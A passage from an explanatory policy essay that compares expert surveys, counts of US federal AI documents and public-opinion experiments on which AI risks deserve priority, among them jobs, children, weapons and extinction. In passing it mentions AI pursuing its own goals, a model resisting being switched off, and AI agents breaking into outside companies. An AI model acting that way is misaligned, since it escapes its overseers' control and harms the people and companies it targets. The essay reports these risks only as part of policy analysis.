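This may mean that experts expect ordinary policy to do more about dangerous AI than about the environmental damage from data centres. If so, it strengthens the case for frontier-safety laws, because the cost-of-delay example depends partly on the share of the risk that a bill removes. Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to fall. But the risk from dangerous capabilities also fell more in proportion, by 44% compared with 29% for environmental harm, so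 the higher starting figure can't fully explain the difference. The evidence is still thin, because only 34 people rated environmental harm and the researchers described the mitigations so briefly that experts may have imagined very different policies.

### What counted as a catastrophe

The study's definition of "catastrophic" is broad. It includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and harms that are hard to quantify, such as the global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, told experts to use the highest severity level that applied if a risk could cause several types of harm. A purely financial loss could therefore count as a catastrophe.

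The 11% for inequality and unemployment and the 12% for weapons do not mean that experts consider the two about equally bad. If two million people each lost a year's pay of $50,000, they would lose $100 billion in total, which would seriously harm a labour market but is not comparable to a pandemic that kills a million people.

Neither figure is the probability of extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Those tournaments had different participants, but the higher threshold must account for much of the gap.

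The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after a pilot test because some AI risks may already cause more damage than that each year.

They also argue that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This argument is persuasive for a catastrophe that kills a million people, but much less so for a $100 billion loss spread across the world economy.

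The estimates may also be too high because specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and because people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a long survey about its dangers. But the experts finished the survey before Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do and before AI agents broke into outside companies, so their figures for hacking may now be too low. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the study identifies what experts think is "worth paying attention to now" rather than what will definitely happen.

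The researchers also showed every expert all 24 risks and asked which three worried them most over the next five years, which is closer to the choice a legislature faces. The experts' answers gave no clear first priority. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked highest, but only 26.8% of experts chose them. The concentration of power followed with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%, while dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%.

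Few participants in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* were policymakers. They included people from the British and South Korean AI institutes and from national governments, but of those who named their type of employer, only 12 worked for a government, compared with 102 at universities. The study therefore shows what researchers would put first, and officials who have to find votes and money might choose differently.

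Harm to children is not one of the 24 categories. A chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm could fall under "toxic content", which includes dangerous advice, or "overreliance", which includes emotional dependence on AI. Sexual images of classmates would probably fall under "fraud and scams", which includes humiliating and sexual imagery.

The severity scale is also poorly suited to harm to children. One to 99 deaths count as the middle of its five levels, so even dozens of suicides would rank well below a $100 billion loss. Overreliance came 20th of the 24 risks for severity but eighth when experts chose their main worries. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may care about things the scale does not fully capture, and children's safety could be one of them.

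### What 684 federal documents cover

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) looked for the same 24 risks in 684 federal documents about AI. They took the documents from AGORA, a Georgetown database that includes executive orders, agency guidance, laws, and bills that Congress never passed. Their cut-off date was 20 January 2026, so the count leaves out Trump's June order on frontier models and Sanders's two bills.

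A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave each document one of three scores for each risk:

- 1 if the document did not mention the risk
- 2 if it mentioned the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures
- 3 if it described measures against the risk with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more

A document counted as covering a risk only if it discussed the risk itself. For example, a bill that set up an oversight office did not count as covering "governance failure" unless it explained how oversight might fail. The researchers chose the model after comparing several models with human reviewers on only six documents, so some of the scores may be wrong.

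| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Toxic content | 38 | 17 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and job quality | 36 | 7 |

The number for weapons and cyberattacks is either 112 or 160, because Hung and colleagues' appendix swaps the descriptions of that risk and fraud.

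Dangerous capabilities appear in more than three times as many documents as either environmental harm or inequality and job quality, and the gap is wider for detailed treatment. Similarly, Biden and Trump gave security agencies specific tasks on frontier models, but on jobs they asked mainly for research and training.

The documents put only some catastrophic risks first. AI pursuing its own goals, the category closest to loss of control, appears no more often than environmental harm and less than half as often as discrimination. Federal officials and lawmakers seem to have written much more about what hostile people or states could do with AI than about AI that acts against its developers' wishes. National security is also the sector they mention most, in 415 of the documents.

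These counts measure attention, and a risk can receive a lot of it without anybody being protected. They give a bill that died in committee the same weight as a law, and a major executive order the same weight as one section of a flood-forecasting bill that lists AI as a possible research topic. A detailed document may also require nothing of companies, as with the tasks on displaced workers in Biden's 2023 order.

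AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that do not refer to AI, so people can be protected from a risk that its documents barely mention. Unemployment insurance covers people who lose their jobs to software, and air-pollution rules can apply to a data centre's gas turbines, but few older laws deal with a model that resists being switched off. The low count for AI pursuing its own goals, 38 mentions, is therefore more worrying than the same count for environmental harm.

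The totals cannot show whether one risk crowded out another. A single document can cover many risks, as Biden's order did, and a document about weapons does not necessarily replace one about jobs. To test for crowding out, researchers would have to check whether attention to some harms fell as attention to others rose, then rule out other causes of the drop.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

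Many critics think talk of existential risk from AI distracts from the technology's present risks. In 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors wanted serious discussion of actual risks, and action to contain them.

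Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed this argument from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews. The first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies turn the discussion towards future risks.
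- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that these effects distract people from the harms AI causes now.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom and also made people worry about extinction. They point out that executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have long dominated policy debates and usually play down the dangers of their products.

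They also give examples of companies and politicians paying attention to present harms. Google switched off an image generator after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. In 2024 Newsom signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. They dispute the second premise by arguing that attention is not always zero-sum, and that a rule aimed at current harms may also reduce extreme ones.

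They concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, somebody worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, while somebody worried about extinction might think cleaning it achieves nothing.

One of these philosophers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion. Their evidence on Newsom is stronger now than when they wrote, because in 2026 he approved measures on children, workers and data centres in the same month that he asked for advice on a kill switch. Their other main example, Biden's 2023 order, is weaker because its tasks on jobs produced only advice and analysis.

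They also cite research showing that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased. This rules out a collapse in attention to present harms, but it cannot show how much attention those harms would have received if talk of extinction had not increased.

The argument is most persuasive when a resource is fixed, such as floor time in the last days of a legislative session. The same worry applies in the other direction. Irwin, for example, fears that a weak chatbot law would crowd out action on catastrophic risk.

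### What 10,800 people thought after reading the headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments to test the argument that such narratives do distract people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split equally between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

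Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

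Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should have worried less about those harms.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The last column is adjusted for the large number of tests the researchers ran, since some would look significant by chance.

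| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
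| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most changes in their views of immediate harms were also upward, but only one of those increases was significant.

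The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the May experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. The fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi therefore found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a slightly weaker claim than the one in their title.

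Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. But they gave the two about the same score for impact. Human extinction would clearly be worse than biased software, so participants probably weren't using the scale to compare how bad the harms would be. The ratings are better evidence of changes in concern about each risk than of how much worse people think one outcome is than another.

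Ratings also allow people to become more worried about one risk without becoming less worried about another, but a legislature with time for only one bill has to choose between them.

The experiments also do not show what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Ministers and committee chairs make those decisions, and they can move money or hearings from one risk to another while the public worries about both as much as before. For example, surveying voters before and after they read about the Bletchley summit would not show whether Britain's £100 million for frontier risks had come at the expense of work on AI's effect on jobs.

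The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines shortly after people read them. Years of news coverage might have a different effect, and so might the events of 2026, when AI agents hacked real companies and extinction was no longer the only vivid story about losing control of AI.

### Jobs and children move people more than extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) take the dangers of advanced AI seriously but advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children rather than extinction. They think warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find an AI takeover hard to connect to their own lives. They hope public pressure over jobs and children will lead to stronger rules on AI in general.

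In October 2025, researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to learn which messages would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

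Of the six message themes, jobs did best, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Because this method forces people to choose, it measures priorities better than asking whether they are "concerned". The two kinds of question can give very different results. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of five countries in June 2025, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about AI disrupting relationships. Those levels of concern look similar, but when people had to choose, messages about extinction did much worse than messages about jobs.

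The message test has weaknesses too. With only three messages on each theme, one badly written message can pull down the average. That happened with mental health, where a line about an AI therapist who made somebody doubt reality did very poorly. People may also reject a message about extinction because they don't believe it, even though they would care if it were true. And the test included no message about data centres or electricity bills, so we don't know where those would rank.

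The jobs messages succeeded, but they may not lead to political pressure. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. Unions can overcome this by acting for their members, as they did in California.

Respondents to Trippenbach and colleagues' five-country survey also ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. AI has probably become more important to American voters since then, judging by NBC's exit poll in November 2026 and the local votes on data centres. But voters did not rank AI against other problems in the NBC poll, or choose between concerns about data centres, jobs and extinction in the local votes.

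Campaigners who follow this advice may get laws on jobs and children without getting any on catastrophic risk. Hawley's chatbot bill, for example, has got further in the Senate than his bill on testing frontier models. The strategy is more likely to work where one measure addresses both kinds of risk. A duty to monitor chatbots for dangerous use might do this.
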